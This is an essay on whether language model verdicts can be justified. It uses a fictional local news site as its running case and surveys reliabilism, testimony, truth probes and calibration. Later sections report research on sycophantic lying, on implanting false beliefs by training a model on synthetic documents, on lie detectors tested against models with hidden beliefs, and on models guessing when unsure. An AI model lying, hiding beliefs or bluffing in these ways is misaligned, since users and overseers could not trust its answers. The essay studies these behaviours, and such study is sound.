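Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version called objective interpretationism. In a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. On this approach, beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, and they need not correspond to structured representations inside the model. Goldstein also treats each conversation as roughly a separate agent, so a model that calls the Ledger reliable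 in one chat and unreliable in another would be two agents that disagree.

This helps with a common objection, reported by Millière and Buckner in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that models' answers vary across prompts and that this counts against their having stable beliefs. But a reader who wants to know what "the model" believes about the Ledger may get no answer, since the belief belongs only to the agent in her own conversation.

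The same behaviour may also have an explanation that doesn't involve beliefs. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that the apparent speaker is a fictional character generated by the model, and that this accounts for the evidence without having to explain how training could produce real mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

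People can rely on a model without resolving this dispute. A thermometer is reliable without having beliefs, and having many beliefs doesn't make a conspiracy theorist reliable. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a reader who discovers that a model usually generates "reliable" for honest newspapers and "unreliable" for dishonest ones can use those words as she would use a thermometer reading. The stronger claim matters for whether the model, as well as its user, can have justification.

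### Whether the difference is only one of calibration

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that models cannot monitor their uncertainty or suspend judgement. One reply from 2026 is that people and models handle uncertainty in much the same way and differ only in how well they do it. It starts from the problem of induction, which is that past observations never guarantee a general conclusion. Every finite reasoner, whether a person or an AI system, therefore has to act on uncertain evidence and needs some way to turn confidence into behaviour, such as answering when confidence is high and declining when it is low. People learn partly from the consequences of their mistakes, whereas models depend on statistical patterns. According to this reply, AI systems that follow a formal protocol can show the behaviour that Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider impossible for models.

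A system that declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold has suspended judgement, at least in its behaviour. The reply therefore counts against the claim that a model "must predict", but it does not show that people and models evaluate evidence in the same way. A smoke alarm also acts on uncertain evidence once it passes a threshold, and nobody thinks the alarm weighs up whether there is a fire. For a reliabilist, the remaining issue is whether the model's confidence is any guide to the truth.

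### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a separate program can check a model's output so strictly that the model's reliability hardly matters. OpenAI's collection of AI-generated results, which includes many proofs in Lean, relies on this kind of check.

$$\det A=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{perm}A=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

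If a model wrote this proof in Lean and left a gap at any step, Lean would reject it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, because a valid proof of a different statement would also pass. For example, if the word "prime" were missing from the statement above, the proof would show only that every number has a larger one. For a long proof, reading the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

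Step-by-step checking also addresses a weakness in Goldman's theory. He concedes in a note that a long series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole, although his principles would still count the resulting belief as justified. If each step of a 200-step argument has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without considering such cases. That is a fair defence of his analysis, but it doesn't help someone who relies on an AI agent to carry out 200 steps.

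The value of a check depends on how often it lets errors through. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With Lean, $b$ is effectively zero, so an accepted proof is correct even if the model produced a thousand failed attempts first. A slightly worse checker gives much less protection. If it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and only one answer in a thousand is correct, about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

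Outside mathematics, checks are rarely so complete. A reporter can phone the people the Ledger quoted, but no single check settles whether the site is reliable. A developer could have a second language model review the first one's verdict, but if both learned from the same text, the second may accept the mistakes that the first tends to make.

Developers can still copy part of the arrangement by requiring a system to attach evidence that someone else can check, and to return "undetermined" when it has none. This would make the individual facts about the Ledger more reliable, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a named owner and an honest corrections page against one invented quotation.

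### Which process and which cases count

A success rate applies to a type of process, and the process behind any one verdict belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 95% of all news sites but only 55% of small local ones. Its verdict on the Ledger, a small local site, comes from a process that is 95% reliable under one description and 55% reliable under the other. Goldman pointed out that a process described so narrowly that it covers only one case must be either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

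Goldman observed that people ordinarily describe belief-forming processes broadly, but had no exact rule for how broadly. He tentatively suggested counting only processes that can work on beliefs with any content. This would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts, which Goldman did not want to count as a source of justification even if the Pope were infallible. It would also exclude believing whatever a particular model generates. The reader's process would then have to be something broader, such as believing what she reads, and tests of that model would provide little evidence of how reliable that broader process is.

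Goldman also decided, with some hesitation, to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. Anyone who applies his theory to a person using a language model therefore has to extend the process beyond the person or accept that the model has beliefs. Extending the process seems better, because then the value of a tested tool doesn't depend on the unresolved dispute over whether models have beliefs.

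The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations linked to the current one. A company choosing a model for thousands of employees may care most about the global figure. A reader with one question about the Ledger should use the figure for the narrowest group of cases that she can recognise and that researchers have tested adequately. She can see that the Ledger is a small local site, which makes 55% the figure to use.

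This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, but it is easier to apply to models than to people. Researchers can run the same model on thousands of newspapers and vary the wording of the question, which they could never do with one person's judgement. They also have to report these conditions, including whether the model had a search tool, because a success rate measured with one may not hold without it.

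### How a user can know that a model is reliable

Under Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that its source is reliable. That is little help to someone whose two chatbots disagree about the Ledger. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

A user could test a model on questions whose answers they already know, but they would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Even then, the questions users can mark themselves are probably about well-known facts, which models tend to get right more often than obscure ones. If the company replaced the model,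 the user would have to repeat the test.

In practice, she would have to rely on tests by other people. Most people do the same with thermometers, which they trust because manufacturers and standards bodies have checked them. A user of a language model needs someone to have similarly tested the version she is using on the kind of question she wants to ask.

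## The view that justification lies in the whole practice, not the model

On the third view, the whole arrangement of people, records, instruments and rules that produced and checked a verdict is what justifies it. It is normal, on this view, to depend on checks made by others, as someone does when she trusts a thermometer because a standards body tested it. Federico Cabitza and Gianluca Colombo defend the view in *Beyond Epistemia*, their July 2026 reply to Quattrociocchi's group. They accept the group's warning that fluent text can take the place of judgement, but reject the comparison between people and models on which the group bases it.

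### An unequal comparison

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgement as slow and biased, but say that the world, other people and institutions continually help to correct its errors. Cabitza and Colombo object that the comparison denies the model similar help by leaving out its search tools, its interface and the people who use it, which they say made a large gap inevitable.

They also think it overstates how well people reason, since people often mistake correlation for cause and give verdicts when they should withhold them. They think people are often reliable because written records, replication and hostile review catch the mistakes that individuals miss. Wineburg and McGrew's historians did poorly when judging websites while working alone, but this does not show that published history is equally unreliable.

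A fairer test would compare a model alone with a person alone, or a newsroom that uses a model with one that does not. The model would still differ from a person in either case, and Cabitza and Colombo agree that it has no lived experience or purposes and cannot take responsibility for what it generates.

### Knowing things through other people

Philosophers have long studied testimony, or what people learn by being told. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He argued that a person has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think someone else has good reason to believe it. A layperson who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with worse beliefs.

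Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it.

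This weakens part of the case for epistemia. A chatbot user may accept an answer without weighing any evidence, but patients accept diagnoses the same way. Hardwig adds, however, that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. A chain from a doctor to a specialist to a clinical trial ends with the people who ran the trial, but a claim that a model made up about the Tarn Valley Ledger can't be traced to anyone who investigated it.

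According to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, the main objection to Hardwig is that people usually have indirect evidence, such as an expert's record of correct predictions. Miller replies by comparing two cases in which a scientist has the same evidence that a colleague is trustworthy, but the colleague's own evidence is sound in one case and defective in the other. Miller thinks the scientist gains knowledge only when that evidence is sound, so part of what justifies his belief must lie outside his own mind. A critic could answer that the scientist was equally justified in both cases and was unlucky in one.

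Miller and Freiman also ask whether instruments can be part of a group that knows something. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied particle physicists at CERN and concluded that they trust "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and procedures together. The philosopher Ronald Giere replied that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions. In his view, people and machines can share the work of finding something out without the whole system knowing it. Cabitza and Colombo don't need Knorr-Cetina's stronger claim, because they assign understanding and responsibility to the people and institutions in a practice.

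### A machine for one phase of writing

Cabitza and Colombo describe a language model as a machine that automates one phase of writing by generating suitable wording from patterns in what people have written. Someone still has to decide what to ask, interpret the text, check it and take responsibility for what happens when people act on it. They compare the model to a telescope, which contributes to knowledge because astronomers control how they use it and argue about the results, even though it does not see as an astronomer does.

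The danger is that the wording looks as if all this work were complete. Cabitza and Colombo use the term "eikotic closure", from a Greek word for what is plausible, for cases where a system presents a plausible continuation as a finished result. Designers can encourage or prevent this without changing the model. For example, a chatbot could show "The Ledger is reliable" as a final answer, or as a draft beside two sources that disagree.

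A true answer can have the same defect if it presents a disputed interpretation as settled. Here Cabitza and Colombo agree with Quattrociocchi's group and disagree with reliabilists, who would consider a good record of true answers enough.

Their design proposals aim to keep the rest of the work visible:

- An interface should separate the passages it retrieved from the text the model composed, and let users trace each claim to its source.
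- It should show conflicts and missing evidence, and slow users down when a mistake would be serious.
- Organisations should record who prompted, revised and approved a text, instead of offering a vague assurance that a human was involved.
- Reviewers should have the skill, access and authority to reject what a model generates.
- Evaluators should test people and the system together, including whether users can find errors and decline to answer when they should.

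The paper is a work of philosophy, and Cabitza and Colombo did not test whether these designs reduce errors.

Scientists disagree about whether their practices need new rules. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) collected four positions in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* Eric Schulz and his co-authors compare a model to a knowledgeable research assistant who makes mistakes. They think the existing rule that authors check their work and answer for it is sufficient. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West object that a model writing a literature review generates claims and then predicts citations to go with them, so the claims do not come from the cited papers. This objection applies less to a system that retrieves the papers first, but someone still has to check its claims against them.

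### One summary in two newsrooms

Suppose the Ledger accuses a councillor of hiding a financial interest and cites a 60-page council audit. Two larger newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, give the audit to the same model and get the same summary, according to which the auditors found that she had failed to declare her interest. In fact, the auditors wrote on page 41 that they could not find her form and had reached no conclusion.

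The Courier's editor pastes the summary into a story without opening the audit. The story doesn't link to the audit, and the newspaper has no complaints procedure. If the councillor objects, nobody there is responsible for investigating.

At the Herald, each sentence of the summary links to a page of the audit, and a named reviewer must open that page before approving the sentence. She reads page 41 and corrects the claim. If she misses the mistake, the councillor can follow the published link and write to a corrections desk with the authority to change the story. Cabitza and Colombo give a similar example, in which a clinician must check and countersign each generated claim before it enters a medical record.

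*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats accountability as a relation among several actors, not a property of the model. At the Herald, the developer would answer for its published test results, the newspaper's software team for the links, and the reviewer for the sentence she approved.

If a share $e$ of summaries contain a serious error and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those errors, the share that reach print with an error is

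$$e(1-d)$$

If 10 of every 100 summaries are faulty, the Courier prints all 10. If the Herald's reviewer catches 70% of them, the Herald prints only 3. But if she has forty summaries to approve in an hour and stops opening the links, she may catch only one and approve the other nine under her name.

If the summary had been correct, both newspapers would have printed the same true sentence. A reliabilist would still prefer the Herald's version because the Herald's process makes fewer errors. Cabitza and Colombo would add that the Herald can show the councillor what the sentence is based on, so she can dispute it.

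### Practices that fail

If justification depends on the practice, people need a way to tell good practices from bad ones. Brett Reynolds offers one in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He evaluates an "arrangement", meaning the model plus the records, tools and reviewers that can still affect a particular answer. He excludes everything else because otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair new errors, which requires all five of the conditions below.

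| What correction requires | How the Herald could fail |
|---|---|
| Information about the facts reaches the arrangement | The link opens an outdated draft of the audit |
| Someone or something can notice the error | The reviewer sees the summary but not the audit |
| The check does not repeat the original mistake | A second model reviews the summary and misreads page 41 in the same way |
| The warning is specific enough to act on | A complaint says only that the story is unfair |
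| The warning leads to a correction in time | The corrections desk replies after the councillor has lost her election |

Reynolds imagines a monitor that correctly warns staff that a thermometer has drifted, but they ignore every warning. The first four conditions hold, but the staff are part of the arrangement, so their failure to act means it has no corrective control.

Real practices fail in similar ways. Miller and Freiman discuss scientific articles whose lead authors merely put their names to other people's work. In commercial drug research, it is getting harder to find anyone who can take responsibility for a trial's results.

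Adding a person can also make verdicts worse. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies. People with AI help often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the two working alone, and on prediction tasks they did worse.

A practice can also run smoothly but serve the wrong purpose. A party newspaper may have careful editors and a strict corrections policy that keep its stories in line with the party. Cabitza and Colombo could exclude it from the practices that justify claims because outsiders cannot contest what it says. But a community of honest astrologers could publish its sources, welcome criticism, name its reviewers and still be unable to predict events. The only way to show what is wrong with their practice is to compare their predictions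 with what happens.

The practice view therefore needs some measure of reliability. Ferrario and colleagues combine practice and reliability by treating the person and the AI as one process, whose outputs are justified if the process is reliable. They look for evidence of reliability in the process's past performance, its fit with the standards of the field, and institutional practices such as training and incident reporting. On their account, a corrections desk is evidence that the Herald is reliable, but it cannot make up for a record of false stories.

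### How far the two sides agree

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also want to regulate the practice around the model, as their recommendations on human review show. They write that evaluators should test the reliability of both the answer and the "pipeline" that delivers it. Cabitza and Colombo acknowledge this overlap and endorse many of the same measures, but the two groups disagree about why those measures matter. Quattrociocchi's group thinks the surrounding practice compensates for what the model lacks, while Cabitza and Colombo think any verdict, including a person's, gets its justification from that practice.

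Cabitza and Colombo support this with an argument from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that people cannot observe their own minds directly and must infer their workings from outward facts. This counts against treating human judgement as self-contained, but it does not show that all justification comes from shared practices. Someone who sees the Ledger's office on fire has good reason to believe it is burning before anyone reviews her report. The practice view is more convincing for claims that nobody can settle by looking, such as whether the Ledger is reliable.

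Quattrociocchi's group regard search tools and citations as only partial remedies, while Cabitza and Colombo reply that these tools can change what people are able to check. The Herald example supports that reply, because the links let the reviewer find the error without any change to the model. When she stops opening the links, Quattrociocchi's worry applies again, because the story looks well sourced although nobody has compared it with the source.

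### When nobody can check the answer

Cabitza and Colombo write that the standing of a generated text "can be adjudicated only downstream", through what people and institutions do with it. They compare the model to a pen, because no description of a pen could show whether a legal argument written with it is sound. But a model, unlike a pen, affects which words are written. If the Herald replaced a model that gets 2% of summaries wrong with one that gets 20% wrong, and its reviewer still caught 70% of the errors, faulty summaries in print would rise from 0.6% to 6%. Their comparison to a telescope is better, and astronomers do study a telescope's optics to learn where the image will be distorted.

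A model's inner workings matter most when checking its output is impossible or impractical. Suppose an agent rates 10,000 news sites overnight and a reviewer checks 100 of them at random. If the agent has made the same serious mistake about 20 sites, or one in 500, there is about an 82% chance that the reviewer's sample includes none of them, since $0.998^{100}\approx0.82$. Anyone who uses the other 9,900 ratings is relying mainly on the model.

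Checks during training can help. Reynolds points out that when developers train a model against a proof checker or software tests, the corrections have a lasting effect on the model. But the checker does not run when a user asks a question.

The model itself can also change. While revising a paper, Schulz and his co-authors could no longer reproduce their original results, probably because the provider had altered the model. A newspaper that tested a model carefully in spring could be relying on a different one by autumn.

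Where no outside check is available, a model could still reduce the harm from its errors by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. It can do this only if something inside it distinguishes a well-supported claim from a guess.

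## Whether models register truth and their own uncertainty

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make two claims that researchers can test by examining a model's internal activity. The first is that a language model cannot distinguish a true sentence from a merely likely one. The second, part of the metacognition fault they describe, is that a model has no signal of its own ignorance. Experiments count against both claims as stated, but the signals researchers have found are fragile and seem to follow what the model's training text supports, which is not always true.

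### How a probe for truth works

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations, in this case to tell true sentences from false ones.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at the final punctuation mark, where information about the whole sentence seemed to collect. They then averaged the activations for the true statements, $\mu^+$, and for the false ones, $\mu^-$. The difference between the averages is the probe's direction:

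$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

To classify a new statement with activations $x$, the probe subtracts the overall average $m$ and computes $\theta\cdot(x-m)$, classifying the statement as true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction $\theta$ would be (2, −1) and the overall average $m$ would be (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.8, 1.1) would score $2\times0.8+(-1)\times(-0.4)=2$, so the probe would classify it as true.

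A probe that works only on sentences like the ones it was trained on could be detecting some feature of them other than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested their probes on new topics. On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

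Negated statements are a harder test, because "not" changes whether a sentence is true without changing the other words. They also help separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although the resulting sentence is false. A probe that detected likely wording would therefore mislabel many negated statements. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on text with likely and unlikely endings, and it did worse than chance where the likelier statements tended to be false.

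Their truth probes were much more accurate on statements containing "not" after training on statements about cities and their negations. On negated statements about Spanish words, these probes were 96% and 99% accurate on the two larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result with a classifier given only the wording, which scored 50%, the level of chance. In the same recheck, probes trained on "larger than" failed when tested on "smaller than", with 7% accuracy on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. The probe that scored 7% got almost every answer backwards, so it had detected something other than truth.

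### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he does not believe them. Levinstein and Herrmann treat a pattern of activations as a representation of truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

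Marks and Tegmark tested the second condition by changing the activations. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word followed by "This statement is:" and recorded $D$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then added $\theta$ to the activations for false statements and measured how far $D$ moved towards its value for true ones:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{false}+\theta}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

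An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. A direction taken from statements about cities and their negations changed how the 13-billion-parameter model labelled statements about vocabulary. Adding it to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements made the model treat them as false, with an effect of 0.97.

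The direction for merely likely text also had a large effect, 0.70 on false statements and 0.54 on true ones. This may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. The intervention is therefore good evidence that the model uses the direction, but the negated sentences are better evidence that the direction has to do with truth.

### Where probes fail

Before these results, Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt an earlier type of probe on another Meta model. The probe classified about 82% of statements about science correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negations to between 53% and 60%. They also tried a method that needs no labels and looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. The resulting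 probes usually detected which sentence contained "not", and their accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was close to chance.

Part of the explanation may be which layers researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes in layers 4 to 10 that were trained on plain statements about cities got nearly all the negated statements backwards, while those in the middle layers classified them well. The early layers seem to encode mostly the form of a sentence, and a more general truth signal appears later. The choice of layer can't be the full explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of their model.

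Probes have more trouble with questions that take several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The model had some information about whether these statements were true, but in a form that the probe trained on two-city lists could not detect. Sums with several operations gave similar results.

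All four models in that study were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. A model that writes out its count before answering doesn't need to have the result by the final full stop, so probing only there could miss much of what a newer model works out. But the failures matter for questions that take several findings to answer, such as whether the Tarn Valley Ledger is reliable.

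Rewording also weakens the signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, but their scores fell steadily as the wording became less like typical training text. The researchers trained new probes for each altered version, so the decline came from the model's activations, not from testing probes on wording they hadn't been trained on. People also struggle with garbled sentences, but a competent reader of French would still know whether Paris is in France if the sentence were translated into French.

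The signal carries over to some other kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", though better with "and". According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes generalize well across most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts within fiction, but fail on sycophantic lying, in which a model agrees with something false to please the user. The paper proposes that models have several truth directions, some general and some limited to one subject. This fits the mixed results better than a single universal direction would.

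### Truth or common belief

"Paris is in France" is true, but nearly everyone also believes it. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their probes could be detecting what is commonly believed. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would produce the same scores, such as being easy to verify online, appearing in textbooks or being acceptable to say. Collecting more examples would rule out some of these. But common belief is harder to rule out, because researchers can only confidently label statements they already know to be true or false, and people mostly agree about those.

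There is also a theoretical reason to expect the signal to follow the training text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. Similarly, a page that contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to include the claim that the earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

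They tested the idea on a tiny network. Each training example contained two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both were correct, and otherwise the researchers replaced both answers with random ones. When there are very many possible answers, working out whether the first fact is correct reduces the network's average error on the second by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

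bits. The saving is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network first memorized the individual facts and then, more slowly, developed activations that separated correct examples from incorrect ones, although nothing in its training labelled them.

This shows that predicting text can produce a truth signal. However, the "correct" answer in this experiment was the most frequent one. If most of the training text repeated the same mistake, this mechanism would register it as true.

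Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a full-sized model in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents consistent with a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model often used the claim in related tasks and defended it under questioning, and probes often failed to distinguish it from the model's genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were easier to expose and produced activations different from those for genuine knowledge. So the signal also reflects how well a claim fits with everything else the model has learned. Very little in the training text could contradict a false claim about the Ledger, so an owner who filled the web with flattering articles might well succeed in implanting one.

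Other evidence suggests that the signal reflects more than popularity. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared methods for telling correct answers from incorrect ones on a test built around common misconceptions. Methods that rely on the model's output probabilities scored between 0.44 and 0.64, about the level of guessing, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. If the activations reflected only what people usually say, the probes should have failed too. But the probes learned from labelled answers, so they may have picked up what misconceptions tend to sound like.

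A cleaner approach is to control how often the model encounters each answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give both solutions the same probability, so any preference for the correct one must come from something else. In mathematics it could come from the rules that correct solutions share, but no such rules connect the names of newspaper owners.

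The implanted falsehoods are a serious problem for building a truth detector, but a smaller one for the view that models have beliefs, since beliefs can be false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes pick up a model's own judgement of what is true, and reports that this signal helps predict when the model will take back a wrong answer.

### When the output contradicts the signal

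A model's words can change without much change in how it internally represents truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and tested them on claims that people of the time accepted, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Llama 3.3 70B, further trained on answers in character, played its roles convincingly. But the probe's score for these outdated claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model stood by the claims 14% of the time.

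More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest shift, a rise of 0.28 for falsehoods about historical atrocities, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, changes a model's behaviour much more widely. A change in what a model generates can therefore leave the internal signal almost unchanged or move it substantially, and the output alone does not show which. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may detect likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

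Probes have done worse on answers that models generate while role-playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 such responses from three models and found that many of eight existing probes failed on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A probe trained only on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully may learn to track the expected answer instead of the true one, because the two are always the same. When they later differ, the probe can fail even though a better one could recover the truth from the same activations, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that a model has no truth signal.

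Success on one test does not make a lie detector reliable in practice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, however, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

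### Signals of not knowing

A model can register that a claim is false without registering that it lacks an answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested in two ways whether models register that they lack an answer. They asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Large models did well at both tasks on familiar kinds of questions, and the predicted chance of success rose when the prompt contained a relevant source. The predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions.

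The first method still works well on ordinary questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the probability that a small model, Qwen2-7B, assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard tests, roughly as well as the activations did. On common misconceptions it scored 0.48, no better than chance, because the model was confident in the popular wrong answer. The method was also more sensitive to rewording than the probes in Haller and colleagues' study. A model's confidence is therefore least useful when the model has learned a common misconception, which is when a user might most want a warning.

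*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, traces part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The method breaks the network's activity into features, patterns that researchers can often match to a concept, and follows how they strengthen or suppress each other. The researchers found that when a user asks about a person, features for declining to answer are active by default. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress the refusal and the model answers "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the model declines to answer. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model claim that Batkin played chess.

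This is direct evidence against the claim that "I don't know" is only a likely string of words. But the mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The Ledger could cause the same error, because many real newspapers have "Ledger" in their names. The researchers also reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

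### Why models guess anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, so a model may guess even when it has a signal that it doesn't know the answer. They propose penalizing wrong answers. On a test with a 75% confidence threshold, a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then gain an average of $0.8-3\times0.2=0.2$ points by answering, while one with a 70% chance would lose $0.2$.

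Figures OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the penalty matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The table applies two scoring rules to these results.

| Points per 100 questions | No penalty | 3-point penalty |
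|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −56 |
| A model that declines every question | 0 | 0 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini made almost three times as many mistakes. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Declining questions at random would not have raised GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy on the rest, so it was probably declining the questions it was more likely to get wrong. Under a 75% threshold, it would still have scored higher by declining every question, but neither model was told about such a threshold.

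The scoring rule also depends on the model's ability to estimate its chance of being right. If a model's internal confidence is 90% but its real chance of being right is 60%, it will answer under the 75% rule and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. A penalty gives developers a reason to train for better calibration, but stating the penalty in a question does not by itself improve the model's estimate.

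Kalai and colleagues also prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which its own probabilities would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false birthdays if it has to give one. The proof does not show that a model has to give one, and a program that looked up answers in a list and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never invent a birthday.

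### Confidence in the signal and in the wording

The confidence a model expresses in words can differ from its internal confidence. A model that estimates a 60% chance that the Ledger is reliable could generate "The Ledger is certainly reliable" or "The Ledger may be reliable", depending on the style its training has encouraged. Readers often take confident wording as a sign of knowledge, so this difference can mislead them.

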